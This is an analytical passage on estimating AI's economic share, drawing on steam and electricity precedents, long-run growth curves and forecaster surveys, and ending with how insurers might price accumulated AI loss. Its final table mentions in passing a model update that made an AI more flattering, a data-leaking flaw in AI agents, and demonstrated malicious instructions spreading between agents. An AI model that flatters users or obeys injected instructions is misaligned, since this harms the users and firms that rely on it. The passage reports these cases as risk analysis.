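Steam's share of mechanical power is a closer counterpart to AI task share, because it measures work done. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives the horsepower of Britain's steam engines, watermills and windmills. Steam's share of the total was 6 percent in 1760, 21 percent in 1800, 47 percent in 1830 and 90 percent in 1870. The figures leave out horses and human muscle, so steam's share of all physical work was smaller than these percentages.

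Crafts also uses growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to growth in output per worker. In this method, a technology's contribution is the growth of its equipment per worker, multiplied by the equipment's share of national income, plus any saving from cheaper equipment. Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew 3.9 percent a year and steam engines earned 2.2 percent of national income. The first part is therefore 0.022 × 3.9, or 0.09 percentage points a year. The annual cost of one horsepower also fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. For the 9.7 million horsepower in use at the end of the period, that saved about £38 million a year, or 1.8 percent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, the saving adds another 0.05 percentage points a year, for a total of 0.14.

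The next table adds railways, which ran on steam.

| Period | Steam's share of power at the end | Income share of steam engines and railways | Points added to yearly growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 21% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 47% | 0.4% | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | no estimate | 1.1% | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 90% | 3.3% | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 98% (1907) | 4.9% | 0.21 |

By 1830, steam supplied almost half of all steam, water and wind power, but its owners earned less than half a percent of national income from it, and it had added almost nothing to growth. Its contribution to growth peaked 80 to 100 years after James Watt patented his engine in 1769. Even between 1830 and 1870, steam accounted for only about a quarter of the growth in output per worker that Crafts's figures imply.

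The delay occurred mainly because early engines were expensive to run. They worked at low pressure and burned about 15 times as much coal for the same work as the best engines of the early twentieth century. Steam power cost a Lancashire textile mill as much per horsepower in 1830 as in 1800, and water power remained competitive for many uses. In 1870, mines and cotton mills still used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services hardly used any.

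These numbers do not measure how much poorer Britain would have been without steam. Some mills would have turned to water power, which would have reduced the loss. Steam may also have had benefits that the engines' owners were not paid for, such as letting factories concentrate in cities. Crafts argues that such effects were negligible before 1850 and probably larger afterwards. Including them would strengthen the finding that steam's effect came late.

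Computers contributed more to growth than steam did, and did so sooner. In the data that Crafts uses for comparison, computers, software and telecommunications equipment earned 3.3 percent of US business income in 1974–90, the same share as steam engines and railways earned in Britain in 1850–70. The US technologies added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, compared with 0.38 for steam, though almost 0.2 points of that gap may reflect the way US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. By 1996–2001, the income share had risen to 6.3 percent and the contribution to 1.79 points, far more than steam ever contributed.

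### Why electricity's gains came after its adoption

Electricity spread much faster than steam. According to Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, electric motors' share of the power capacity driving US factory machinery rose from 0.3 percent in 1889 to 5 percent in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929.

At first, electric motors changed factories little. A typical factory had one large steam engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. Owners replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor, and finally each machine. That last step let them arrange machines in the order the work required, rather than in rows beneath a shaft.

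Labour productivity in US manufacturing grew 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent a year afterwards. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the acceleration to factories built around electric power. Devine also attributes some of it to the spread of large, professionally managed companies, so electricity was probably not the only cause. Still, the timing suggests that a technology can do half the work in a sector before most of the productivity gains appear. If AI follows this pattern, output figures from its first decade will understate its eventual effect.

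### Land's falling share as a precedent for labour

The Industrial Revolution also reduced the economy's dependence on land, which had limited growth much as the supply of workers does today. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates when this happened and when productivity began to grow in England.

Bouscasse and colleagues infer England's productivity growth from wages and population, because wages fall when more people share the same land unless productivity improves. Plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity had grown little in between. During the seventeenth century, wages and population started to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth was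 zero before 1600, about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860.

Five percent a decade is slow for an industrial revolution. Their explanation for the rest of the acceleration is that production came to depend less on land. They model output as

Y = A × Z^α × K^β × L^(1 − α − β),

where Z is land, K is capital, L is labour and A is productivity, which changes over time. The exponents measure how much each input matters: 1 percent more land raises output by α percent. From 1760 to 1860, land's exponent fell from 0.54 to 0.29, while capital's rose from 0.23 to 0.35 and labour's from 0.23 to 0.36. The evidence comes mainly from rents. Labour and capital grew very quickly, which should have made land scarce and expensive, but rents rose only modestly. If Bouscasse and colleagues hold the exponents constant, they need productivity growth of 16 percent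 per decade to fit the same data.

Coal is the likely reason. Horses, human muscle and firewood all need land to grow feed, food or trees, whereas a coal mine takes up very little. Coal supplied 11 percent of energy in England and Wales in 1560 and 92 percent in 1850.

If labour and capital both grow 2 percent a year while land stays fixed, output grows (1 − α) × 2 percent, where α is land's exponent. That is 0.9 percent a year with the 1760 exponent and 1.4 percent with the 1860 exponent, even without new ideas. If land did not matter, output would grow 2 percent. Replacing an input that nobody can produce with one that people can produce therefore speeds up growth. Chips that do people's work would replace labour in this way.

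Some parts of this precedent are weaker than they look. The exponents come from a model rather than from measured income shares. If land and labour were complements, landowners' share of income started below 0.54. The rent data also show that land became less important, but not why. Steam engines supplied only 35,000 horsepower in 1800, so much of the early change must have come from burning coal for heat or from other sources, such as imported food.

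Growth speeds up further if higher output quickly leads to more inputs, such as workers or chips. When England adopted coal, this feedback was weak, because a doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. It could be much stronger with AI, because companies can spend their profits on more chips within a year or two.

One test of whether AI is becoming a replacement for labour that machines can produce would be how much human labour goes into AI itself. In Korinek and McKelvey's accounts, wages are only about 4 percent of AI's value added. This figure leaves out the labour used to produce the chips, buildings and electricity that their imaginary AI island imports, and people elsewhere do much of that work. Measuring labour's share along the whole supply chain would show how close AI is to being such a replacement.

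Land's exponent fell by 46 percent over a century, or about 0.6 percent a year. If labour's share of US income fell from 60 percent at that rate from 2026, it would be about 57 percent in 2035. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, it reaches 45 percent by 2030. At land's rate, that fall would take about 45 years instead of four.

Landowners did not become poorer in absolute terms as their share fell, because rents still rose somewhat. Writers on AI often cite another warning from the period, the stagnation of British wages around 1800, as an example of the gains from new technology going to owners of capital. Bouscasse and colleagues instead attribute the stagnation to rapid population growth. If they are right, the episode is poor evidence about how automation affects wages.

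### Curves fitted to all of human history

A bolder approach is to fit a mathematical curve to total world output over thousands or millions of years, without considering particular technologies. Growth was close to zero for most of that time and is now about 3 percent a year, so most of these curves predict further acceleration.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) treats history as a series of steps to faster growth. In the May version, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it is moving towards doubling every 6.3 years under industry. If the next step is as large as earlier ones, the economy will then double about every two weeks. A December revision shortens that doubling time to days.

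Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a smooth curve instead. In its simplest form, if y is world output,

growth rate = s × y^B,

where s and B are constants. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent (2^0.55 = 1.46). Output on such a curve becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate) years. The full model adds random shocks and depreciation. Its median date for infinite output is 2047, and the probability that growth never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

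Forecasts of this kind do not deserve such confidence. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7 percent a year. At that rate, the simple formula gives 1 ÷ (0.55 × 0.037), or about 50 years, until the explosion, which moves it from 2047 to around 2069. To get 2047 from the formula, growth in 2019 would have to be 6.5 percent. The curve fits ten thousand years of history well but fits the most recent decades poorly, and those decades matter most for a forecast.

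The older data are also weak, because nobody recorded world output in ancient times. Hanson uses a series by the economist Brad De Long, who calculated early output from population estimates, so the ancient part of the curve mostly reflects population size. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures because they came from a single source published in 1960.

Even with perfect data, several curves would fit past growth and imply different futures. Hanson compares two ways of combining the growth modes that fit about equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 percent. The first gives the two-week doubling time, while the second gives a doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years. The first also puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996. Earlier smooth curves have failed. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026,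 and the smooth curve that best fit Hanson's data reached infinity in 2004.

Other economists reject compounding. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If TFP starts at 100 and gains 1 a year, it grows 1 percent in the first year but 0.5 percent a year by the time it reaches 200. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that the yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On this view, growth rates gradually fall between rare jumps in the yearly gain, and AI might or might not cause the next jump.

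The acceleration has a plausible explanation, so modelling it involves more than fitting a curve. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that this feedback can explain both thousands of years of acceleration and the steady growth of rich countries over the last 150 years. The feedback stopped because people had fewer children as they became richer. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that if ideas get harder to find, even steady growth requires a growing population, so the growth rate's failure to rise since 1880 is unsurprising.

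AI could restart the feedback if output can buy chips that do the work of additional researchers. If so, the long-run curves are modest evidence that explosive growth is possible once AI can do research, but they give almost no indication of when it would happen. Roodman also interprets the result loosely, as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it has recently appeared and could collapse as well as accelerate.

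### Projecting AI's share to 2035

A more concrete projection can be made from adoption records, by assuming that the ratio of AI's work to all other work will grow as fast as the same ratio did for an earlier technology. Electricity went from 5 to 53 percent of US factory power in the 20 years to 1919, so the ratio of electric to other power grew 22-fold, or about 17 percent a year. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI did 1.4 percent of labour's tasks in mid-2026, a ratio of 0.0142. After nine years of 17 percent growth, the ratio would be 0.0142 × 4.05 = 0.058, meaning AI would do 5.4 percent of the tasks.

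| Precedent | Observed change | Yearly growth of the ratio | AI's starting share | AI's share in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, in British mechanical power | 6% to 47%, 1760–1830 | 4% | 1.4% of labour's tasks | 2.0% |
| Electricity, in US factory power | 5% to 53%, 1899–1919 | 17% | 1.4% of labour's tasks | 5.4% |
| Computers, in US business income | 3.3% to 6.3%, about 1982–98 | 4% | 0.8% of GDP | 1.2% |

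Unlike the other two figures, the computer figure measures what owners of computers earned, so the table applies it to AI's share of GDP. Computers' share of the work done must have grown much faster, since their prices were falling steeply.

How the forecaster lines up the dates matters more than which precedent they choose. Electricity spread fastest at the beginning. It supplied about 1.4 percent of factory power around 1895 and 11 percent nine years later, so starting AI at 1.4 percent and following electricity's actual path doubles the result for 2035. The forecaster can instead count from each technology's first use. Electric motors first drove factory machines in 1883. If AI's equivalent year is 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, then 2035 corresponds to about 1896 and a share of 2 percent. If it is 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, 2035 corresponds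 to 1906 and a share of 16 percent. Electricity alone can therefore support any figure for 2035 from 2 to 16 percent.

The projection is more useful for judging other scenarios. If AI spread as electricity did, it would do 3.8 percent of labour's tasks at the start of 2030, almost the same as the 4 percent in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario. In their extreme scenario, the share is 30 percent. To reach that, the ratio of AI's work to other work would have to grow more than 2.6-fold every year, whereas the same ratio for electricity grew by about a third a year in its fastest decade. Electricity was also most useful in factories, so its share of work was smaller in the whole economy than in factories, which makes even the modest scenario fairly quick by historical standards.

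### How far the analogy holds

Whether AI will spread faster than electricity depends on what slowed the earlier technologies down. High costs slowed the spread of steam power, and those costs fell by 80 percent between 1830 and 1910. In Zhu's index, the price of AI at constant capability fell 40 percent a year. At that rate, it would fall by 80 percent in just over three years, if the price resumes its fall and answers stop getting longer. Firms can also use AI on computers they already own.

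The benefits of electricity were delayed largely because factories had to be redesigned, and AI may face more of this kind of delay. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every form, meeting and approval is like a factory that installed an electric motor but kept its old drive shafts. Cheaper AI does not remove this delay, although AI might help with the redesign.

Early adoption of AI has been fast compared with that of electricity. David (1990) notes that only 3 percent of US homes had electric light in 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison began selling electricity. By late 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, 18 percent of US firms used AI. Counting users exaggerates how much work AI does, but AI still does an estimated 1.4 percent of labour's tasks, while electricity supplied 0.3 percent of factory power six years after the first motors.

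Some forecasters infer much faster change from AI's growing abilities. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* considers what would happen if the fraction of tasks that AI cannot do halved every six months. An AI that could do half of an industry's tasks would then be able to do 97 percent of them two years later. The essay acknowledges that this ignores the time firms need to adopt AI, and that automation has been slow and steady over the past 80 years. It also notes that US GDP per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, computers and the internet. That steady rate is a good reason to doubt that any one technology will raise growth, although growth might have slowed without these earlier technologies.

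Economists study steam, electricity and computers because they succeeded, so using them as precedents also biases the projection upwards. Nuclear power once seemed just as promising, but after 70 years it supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity. If a forecaster gives AI a 70 percent chance of following electricity's path to 11 percent in 2035 and a 30 percent chance of stalling at 1.4 percent, the average forecast drops to about 8 percent. The correction should probably be small, since AI already brings in far more revenue than most failed technologies did.

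The most serious problem with the analogy is that earlier machines replaced muscle and particular skills, and people moved to the work that remained. According to *'Mechanization Takes Command'*, a study of nineteenth-century US manufacturing, mechanisation cut the time needed to complete production tasks by 85 percent. Yet Devine's figures show that total hours worked in US manufacturing more than tripled between 1879 and 1919, while output grew sixfold. Machines needed operators, mechanics and clerks, and people bought more goods as prices fell. In England, too, production came to depend more on labour and less on land.

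If AI can also do the work it creates, that second step fails, and none of these precedents shows how quickly growth or labour's share would then change. Adoption records are therefore a reasonable guide while AI mostly assists people, but become less reliable as AI does more of its work without human involvement.

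## Comparing the estimation methods

Much of the disagreement about AI's size in 2030 comes from measuring different things. The first four figures below describe the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, so they assume the same AI, used to the same extent in the same economy. The fifth projects the recent growth of AI GDP forward five years.

| Measure, about 2030 | Value | Where it comes from |
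|---|---|---|
| AI task share, labour's tasks | 12% | 30% of tasks affected × 40% of instances done with AI |
| AI task share, all tasks | 7.2% | The same work as a share of base-year spending |
| TFP gain | 3.1% | The savings on that work |
| AI output gain | 8.3% | The TFP gain plus extra capital, less lost employment |
| AI-sector value added | 33% of GDP | 0.8% in 2025, with AI GDP growing 140% a year |

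Differences in definition alone produce a fourfold spread, from 3.1 to 12 percent. The 33 percent estimate, however, conflicts with the scenario behind the other figures. AI GDP excludes wages, so almost none of that third would go to workers. If the rest of the economy kept dividing its income as it does now, labour's share of income would fall from 60 to about 40 percent. It falls only to 56 percent in the substantial scenario and to 45 percent in the extreme one.

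### What each method can support

The next table compares the methods themselves. The horizons are rough judgements about how long each method's main assumption is likely to hold.

| Method | What it measures | Most influential assumption | Usable horizon | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending measurement | AI-sector value added | What counts as AI, and the markup on computing | The present | Misses work that AI does cheaply |
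| Trend extrapolation | Future AI-sector value added | How long recent growth lasts | A year or so | Ignores who would pay for the output |
| Task estimates | AI task share, TFP and output gain | How capable AI becomes and how much firms use it | About five years | Errors in the inputs multiply |
| Growth models | Growth at a given level of automation | How much output depends on tasks AI can't do | Decades, for "if–then" claims only | Dates and investment levels can be far off |
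| Historical analogy | Speed of adoption | Which year of an earlier technology matches today | About ten years, while AI mostly assists people | No earlier machine could replace people in general |
| Expert forecasts | What informed people believe | How far past growth is a guide | About five years | Respondents stay close to familiar numbers |

The methods work better together than alone. Spending and usage data provide the starting point for a projection, which a task estimate can extend to about 2030. Comparisons with earlier technologies show whether the assumed speed of adoption has any precedent, and a growth model shows what could follow if automation continued. Only expert forecasts estimate how likely each path is.

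### The spread of growth forecasts

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that published forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. It puts the resulting gap in US GDP at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. That seems about double the correct figure for a single year, since ten years of 32 percent growth would raise GDP from $31 trillion to about $500 trillion.

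Cunningham lists figures from 14 studies published between March 2023 and September 2025. The studies include several task estimates, GATE, forecasts by Goldman Sachs, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), and a growth model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Twelve of the 14 studies give figures below 3 percentage points a year.

| Forecast | Figure, per year | What the figure is |
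|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | Added TFP growth, United States |
| Arnon | 0.15 points | Added productivity and GDP growth, United States, to 2035 |
| IMF | 0.2 points | Added productivity growth, Europe, over five years |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | 0.25–0.6 points | Added TFP growth, United States |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | Added labour productivity growth, United States, in the decade after widespread adoption |
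| BIS | 2.5 points | Added GDP growth, if AI adds 1.5 points to productivity growth |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% | Total growth, if AI automates all work within 20 years |
| GATE | 30% | Total growth of world output by 2035 |

The highest figures are total growth rates, so AI's contribution is 2 or 3 percentage points lower. The estimates also cover different periods, and Goldman Sachs' covers a decade that begins only once most businesses have adopted AI, which may be years away.

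Some of the 14 studies reuse figures from earlier work, so they can't be counted as 14 independent estimates of modest growth. The IMF study reuses Acemoglu's figures for task exposure, adoption and cost savings almost unchanged. The BIS took its 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth from earlier work, including Goldman Sachs' forecast.

### What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey on the question. It reports forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

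For the main growth question, respondents forecast the annualized percentage change in US real GDP from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 and from 2045 to 2050. They gave an overall forecast, then separate ones for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Under rapid progress, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots do housework in any home in the world.

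| Median forecast of yearly US growth | 2025–30, overall | 2025–30, rapid AI progress | 2045–50, overall | 2045–50, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Most government and private forecasters expect about 2 percent growth to 2030, so the economists are slightly more optimistic. Five years at 3.3 percent instead of 2 would leave GDP 6.5 percent higher. That is less than the 8.3 percent gain in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, where AI does no physical work. This is partly because the growth period ends almost a year before the date at which the scenario describes AI's abilities. But the median economist expects only 3.5 percent growth two decades later. The reason the economists gave most often was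 that new technologies take decades to spread. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Respondents were estimating the chance that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would choose each scenario most often as the best match, so the 14 percent is not quite the probability that AI will do everything the rapid scenario describes.

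Only about 3 percent of the economists and AI experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited, though reweighting for experience and region changed the results little. A bigger concern is that respondents saw charts of past growth while forecasting, which may have kept their forecasts close to past rates.

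The economists also expected people to use generative AI in 10 percent of US work hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3.35 percent in 2024. People still do most of the work in an hour when they use AI, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the 12 percent of labour's tasks in the substantial scenario. Korinek and colleagues put AI's share of labour's tasks at 1.4 percent in mid-2026. If the ratio of 1.4 percent of tasks to 3.35 percent of hours stayed the same, 10 percent of hours would correspond to about 4 percent of tasks, as in the modest scenario.

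Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a separate panel's forecasts, from April and May, of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

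People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. Multiplying by the condition's 80 percent probability gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, and moves the date when the chance reaches 50 percent to the late 2050s. But the panel may be too cautious about AI's abilities. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have 80 percent reliability on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

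In June and July, the expert panel forecast growth in advanced economies. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects 5 percent growth in 2050 and gives a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Even 10 percent is only a third of the 30 percent growth that economists usually call explosive.

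### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

Cunningham concludes that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, not about how economies respond to it, and that many economists assume no further progress in AI. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) compare five published futures in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* and give a similar explanation: AI researchers expect AGI, most economists do not, and the low estimates cover only models such as GPT-4.

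Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance of economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts:

- 79 percent is each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario.
- 16 percent is disagreement between economists about growth within the same scenario.
- 5 percent is each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur.
- 0.3 percent is disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are.

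The last part is tiny because most economists think even rapid progress would add only about 1 percentage point to growth. The middle half of them put the probability of rapid progress between 7 and 20 percent, and moving from one end of that range to the other changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. Their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario vary much more, with the middle half between 2.9 and 4.5 percent.

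The calculation understates disagreement about AI because it merges slow and moderate progress into one scenario. The middle half of economists put the chance of slow progress between 17 and 60 percent, and median growth is 0.6 percentage points lower under slow progress than under moderate progress. Separating them could add about 0.26 points of disagreement, which is still less than the spread of growth forecasts within either scenario. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people may imagine different AI from the same description.

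The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different groups. Acemoglu's estimate and GATE's rest on enormously different assumptions about AI, and few of the surveyed economists expect anything like GATE's full automation. But if the economists agreed about AI, most of their disagreement about growth would remain. GATE produces explosive growth once AI has automated 50 to 70 percent of tasks, whereas the median economist expects 3.5 percent growth in a world where AI surpassed people at most tasks long ago. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would not settle this disagreement, because it is about economics.

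AI Frontiers suggests watching whether AI affects pay in work such as nursing and teaching, where success is hard to measure, as well as in copywriting. It also suggests watching whether heavily regulated industries such as health care adopt AI, and whether research output starts to grow with computing power instead of with the number of researchers. Pay data will be the hardest to interpret, since wages depend on much besides AI. Research output bears most directly on explosive growth, but patents and clinical trials lag discoveries by years.

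### Tests of a defensible estimate

Other people should be able to understand a forecast about 2030, recalculate it and find out what would change it, even though nobody can prove it right today.

An estimate should name its measure, place and date. The most favourable scenario in Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* raises GDP by 8 percent, almost the same as Korinek and colleagues' 8.3 percent. But the Oxford Economics figure is for the G7 countries in 2060, so it represents a far smaller effect on growth. Historical analogies meet this standard least well, because steam's share of horsepower and computers' share of income correspond only loosely to AI's share of tasks.

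An estimation method's inputs should be public. Most of the main studies publish theirs, but some are guesses, such as Korinek and McKelvey's even split between training and inference or Korinek and colleagues' adoption rates for 2030. Surveys publish their questions, but nobody can recalculate a respondent's judgement.

Income shares should sum to one, but a careless extrapolation can break this rule. In the extrapolation, the ratio of AI's value added to everyone else's rises 2.29-fold each year. Mistakenly multiplying AI's 0.8 percent share of GDP by that factor, instead of multiplying the ratio, gives a share of 50 percent after five years and more than 100 percent after six. Full models of the economy, such as GATE and that of Korinek and colleagues, rule out this error by construction. The short task formula gives no income shares, so it cannot show who gains. Surveys ask about growth,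 wages and labour's share separately, so the median answers may be inconsistent with each other.

A method's estimates should also agree with what has happened since 2023. Spending measurement does best, because worldwide chip sales provide a partly independent check. GATE does worst, because it predicted $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025. Task estimates vary, since Korinek and colleagues start from actual use in 2026, while the older ones describe the AI of 2023. Historical analogies fit only loosely, because AI has so far spread faster than electricity did. The surveyed economists expected labour's share of income in US nonfarm businesses to be 54.3 percent in 2030, but BLS already put it at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Data revisions may explain part of that gap, and AI may have little to do with the rest.

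A range reported with the main reason for its width is much more useful than a single number. That width varies enormously between methods. The assumed markup on computing changes estimated AI GDP in 2025 by a factor of 1.6, while the choice of starting year changes the projection from electricity by a factor of eight. In growth models, the elasticity of substitution can change the maximum output from automating half of all tasks by a factor of nearly 60. The range should also include bad outcomes, such as Oxford Economics' least favourable scenario, in which AI disappoints investors and G7 GDP in 2060 is 4 percent lower.

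Probabilities need a stated source, and leaving them out, as Korinek and colleagues do for their scenarios, is better than inventing them. Survey probabilities have one, though it is only the opinion of a particular group. Sytsma's and Tadepalli's percentages come from simulations, so they depend on the input ranges the researchers chose. Roodman's 1 in 10^69 is the chance of avoiding explosive growth if the fitted curve is right, and it doesn't include the much larger chance that the curve is wrong.

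By these tests, a full task-based model with current usage data is the most defensible basis for estimates to about 2030. It is the only method here that estimates AI's share of tasks, the output gain and labour's income for the same economy. Its weakest point is adoption, so anyone using it should report results for several adoption rates.

### How averages hide the tail

Weighting the economists' growth forecasts by their scenario probabilities gives

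0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.5 percent,

the same as their overall forecast. This average looks like an ordinary year. It gives no hint that under rapid progress, the economists' combined forecasts imply about a 14 percent chance that fewer than 45 percent of US adults will be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 62 percent now.

The results also depend on how researchers combine forecasts. If nine people see a 10 percent chance of growth above 4 percent, and a tenth person sees a 10 percent chance of growth above 30 percent, the median threshold is 4 percent and doesn't reflect the tenth person's view. Pooling averages everyone's full probability distribution, so it retains that view. For growth in 2045–50 under rapid progress, the economists' median 90th percentile is 7.0 percent, while the pooled figure is 8.4 percent. Karger and colleagues prefer medians for their main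 results because medians are probably more accurate. Pooling is more useful for risk work, though the pooled figures here still understate the tail because the researchers capped growth at 10 percent.

Averaging growth rates can also produce a future that nobody expects. If 2 percent and 32 percent annual growth were equally likely, the average rate would be 17 percent, which multiplies GDP 4.8-fold in ten years. The two possible outcomes are actually 1.2-fold and 16-fold, with an average of 8.6-fold. Averaging obscures extinction even more. O'Neill and colleagues plot extinction as one of five paths of GDP per person, and giving all five equal weight would make it look like a one-fifth reduction in average income.

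In a risk model, using the average AI share in place of the separate scenarios is most misleading when losses rise faster than AI use. Suppose expected loss is proportional to the square of AI's task share, as it is if both the number of incidents and the value exposed grow in proportion to use. AI's share of labour's tasks is 4, 12 and 30 percent in the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. With illustrative probabilities of 45, 45 and 10 percent, the average share is 10.2 percent, and its square is 104. Squaring each share first and then averaging gives 162. Using the average share therefore misses more than a third of the expected loss. The extreme scenario accounts for over half of that loss, although its probability is only 10 percent.

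Real probabilities for these scenarios do not exist. Using the economists' 14 percent for the extreme one would be wrong, because their rapid scenario describes what AI can do, whereas the extreme scenario depends heavily on how much firms use AI. An analyst can instead calculate the loss in each scenario and work out how likely the extreme one must be to account for half of the expected loss. In this example, that probability is about 8 percent if the other two scenarios are equally likely.

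## Turning AI's share of output into economic exposure and loss

To turn an estimate of AI's share of output into an estimate of loss, an insurer has to work out five things: how much activity depends on AI, how much of that relies on one provider or has the same flaw, how long an interruption would last, how much of the work people could do another way, and who would bear the remaining loss. Economists have usable estimates for the first, but the others require data that hardly anyone collects. As a result, the trillion-dollar figures in discussions of AI risk usually come from scenarios about something else.

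### How much depends on one provider

Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI did 1.4 percent of labour's tasks in mid-2026. Labour receives about 60 percent of a US GDP of $30 trillion, so work that would once have cost roughly $250 billion a year now depends on AI. (This is close to Korinek and McKelvey's figure for AI GDP only by coincidence.)

Three companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, supply most of the models behind this work. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put their combined share at over 80 percent, or about 27 percent each if they were equally large. An outage at one of them would cost

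value of AI-dependent work × provider's share × length of outage in years × fraction that nobody can do another way.

If the outage lasts a month and people can do half the work without AI, the loss is $250 billion × 0.27 × 1/12 × 0.5 = $2.8 billion. In the extreme scenario for 2030, AI does 30 percent of labour's tasks. The same outage would then cost 21 times as much, about $60 billion, even if GDP had not grown.

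The provider's share is less certain than the 80 percent figure suggests. The figure comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures and covers what businesses pay to connect their software to AI models. It excludes chatbot subscriptions. A company that spends heavily on AI also may not depend on it for anything urgent. Trout and colleagues sometimes call the figure a share of "deployments", although it measures spending.

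Insurers know even less about individual customers. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from the risk-modelling company CyberCube, notes that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not easily what for, or whether Claude assists staff or replaces them. Questionnaires help, but the answers soon go out of date. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers measure AI use directly, for example by counting calls to the model. Insurers usually judge a customer's size by revenue or headcount, and neither changes when a company moves an AI system from a pilot into daily operations.

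### Causes that affect many firms at once

Trout and colleagues identify six sources of accumulation risk from AI.

| Common cause | How losses would spread | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI model providers | A flaw in one model reaches every product built on it | OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more flattering in 2025 and reversed the change a week later |
| Cloud companies | Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60 percent of cloud computing | Outages of whole regions |
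| Popular applications | One bug affects every customer | Researchers found a flaw in all of Salesforce's AI agents that could leak customer data |
| Weaknesses common to all models | One attack works against every provider | Demonstrations only, such as malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent |
| Interactions between agents | Agents react to each other and amplify an error, as trading programs do in a flash crash | Experiments and small incidents |
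| Court rulings and new laws | One decision makes thousands of firms liable | Unexpected legal changes helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s |

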